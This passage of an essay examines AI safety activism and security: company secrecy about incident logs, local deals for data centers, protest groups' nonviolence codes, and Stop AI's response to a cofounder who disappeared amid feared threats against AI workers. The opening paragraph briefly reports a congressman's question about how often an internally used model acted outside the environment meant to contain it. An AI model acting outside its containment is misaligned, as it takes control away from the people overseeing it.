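Outsiders already struggle to get such records. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), the congressman complained that Anthropic had not released logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. He also said the company had not answered a question about how often in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside the environment meant to contain it. Safety researchers need this kind of information, though logs can contain sensitive technical details. The dispute was not about physical security, but an attack on staff would give companies another reason to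 withhold such information.

Designating AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity, could add to the secrecy. Boguslaw reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has urged the government to do this. The designation might help companies prepare for attacks, but he warns that it would also give them more access to government intelligence and more influence over whom agencies regard as a threat. Abrams notes that the Justice Department has already argued that Elon Musk's company xAI is "vital" to national security.

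The harm to safety research is hard to measure because there is no public list of audits that didn't happen. One sign of it would be a company citing staff safety when it refuses to release a document that contains no names, places or schedules. Companies could reduce the temptation to use staff safety as an excuse by having different people make decisions about physical security and about publishing safety results.

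### Whether local benefits look like bribes

Developers often offer a town tax revenue, jobs or money for schools, but these offers can backfire. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository there. About 51 percent said yes. When the researchers added a generous yearly payment to every resident, only about 25 percent did. People who had been willing to accept the repository as a duty apparently disliked being paid to do so. The question was hypothetical, however, and people may respond differently to a real contract.

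It is also harder to present hosting a data center as a civic duty than hosting the country's nuclear waste, so offering payment may destroy less goodwill. Residents complain mainly about noise, water and electricity bills. A binding promise that households won't pay for the new power lines directly addresses the complaint about bills. A new playground addresses none of these complaints, and a resident whose bill has gone up may see it as a bribe.

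The timing of an offer of local benefits probably matters as much as its size. If officials sign a secrecy agreement, negotiate for months and then announce a gift, residents will wonder what the officials got in return. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a board of residents heard both sides of the recombinant DNA dispute before the council decided, and won conditions about safety rather than money. A bargain over a data center can count as fair only if the town can refuse it. Developers can tell that an offer has failed when residents ask who negotiated it instead of arguing about its size. No local benefit will satisfy people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, because their objection isn't about the site.

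### Codes of nonviolence

PauseAI's American branch has the most detailed rules of the campaign groups. Besides the pledge and the vetting of signs, it plans protests with the authorities and security staff at the site, and it assigns a volunteer to make sure nobody blocks the sidewalk, according to its statement reprinted with WIRED's report. Such rules take little effort and make the group easier to distinguish from a violent one, which matters if a negative flank effect is likely.

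However, enforcing a code of conduct can push a dangerous person out of sight. When a moderator deletes a violent post and bans its author, the people most likely to notice him getting worse no longer hear from him. A group could follow up on a ban with a private conversation, and call the police if he has mentioned a target, a weapon or a plan. It shouldn't report someone merely for despairing or for disagreeing with nonviolence in principle, or members will stop speaking honestly.

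Cutting ties with someone also has limits, because it can protect an organization's reputation without taking away that person's audience. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman over his remark about burning down laboratories, but Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that he then launched his own organization to tell the public about extinction risk.

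### Stop AI's missing cofounder

Stop AI faced a much harder decision in November 2025, after one of its cofounders assaulted a member over access to the group's money. The group said the victim feared that the cofounder might buy a weapon and use it against AI company employees.

Stop AI kept him away from the money, told the police about its concerns and expelled him. Members met with him later on the day of the assault, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They were still in contact with him on the evening of Thursday, November 20, and did not think he was an immediate threat or had a weapon. On Friday morning they found his home unlocked and empty. According to Techdirt, he had been due at a press conference with the group's other defendants at 8 a.m. Stop AI then contacted security staff at the major American AI companies and published a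 statement naming him.

Just before 11 a.m., police received a 911 call about threats near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI circulated three photographs of the suspect and told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Fortune (2026) reported in April that he was still missing.

Stop AI did most things well. Blocking the money removed one possible way for him to buy a weapon, and the group warned the police before it was sure of the danger, even though this did some harm to its own reputation. It also kept talking to him after expelling him, so it quickly learned that he had gone. The companies apparently heard only after he disappeared. An earlier, private warning might have given them more time, but it would have put him on several corporate watch lists when the group did not yet consider him an immediate threat.

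Naming him publicly was the hardest choice. It let other possible targets take precautions, but it also tied his name to a feared attack that had not happened, and could have made him less willing to come back. Stop AI tried to offset this by asking him to get in touch and telling him that he hadn't "yet crossed a line you can't come back from." One reader objected that his time working on AI had to be over. Another took the message to mean only that he hadn't seriously hurt anybody. The group could have satisfied both readers by saying plainly that he could not rejoin but that people would still help him.

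No attack followed, but this doesn't prove that the warnings worked, because nobody knows whether he ever intended one. Other groups can still copy the useful parts of the response. Before any crisis, they could require two people to approve large payments, and they could decide who would call the police and who would stay in touch with the person.

### Describing the danger without despair

In the press release for that Friday's event, the cofounder said that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of everyone, including the people he loved. By Mowshowitz's rule, the group should have kept the forecast and cut the comparison to murder. An editor might also have asked whether the cofounder was all right.

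Companies have the same problem with wording. Fortune argues that AI laboratories have fed public fear by spending years advertising their own products as dangerous. Amodei has replied that distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry, rather than warnings from AI leaders, is the main reason people dislike AI. He may be right, but warnings that have little effect on average opinion could still frighten a few people badly.

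A warning is better if it includes something the listener can do, such as speaking at a hearing next month or calling a senator about a particular bill. Campaigners should be careful with the phrase "last chance," because most bills fail, and a supporter who believed the phrase will think nothing lawful is left. They can say what they will try next if the bill fails. If supporters on a group's forum keep asking what is left besides violence, the group should change how it talks, and a moderator should contact the people asking.
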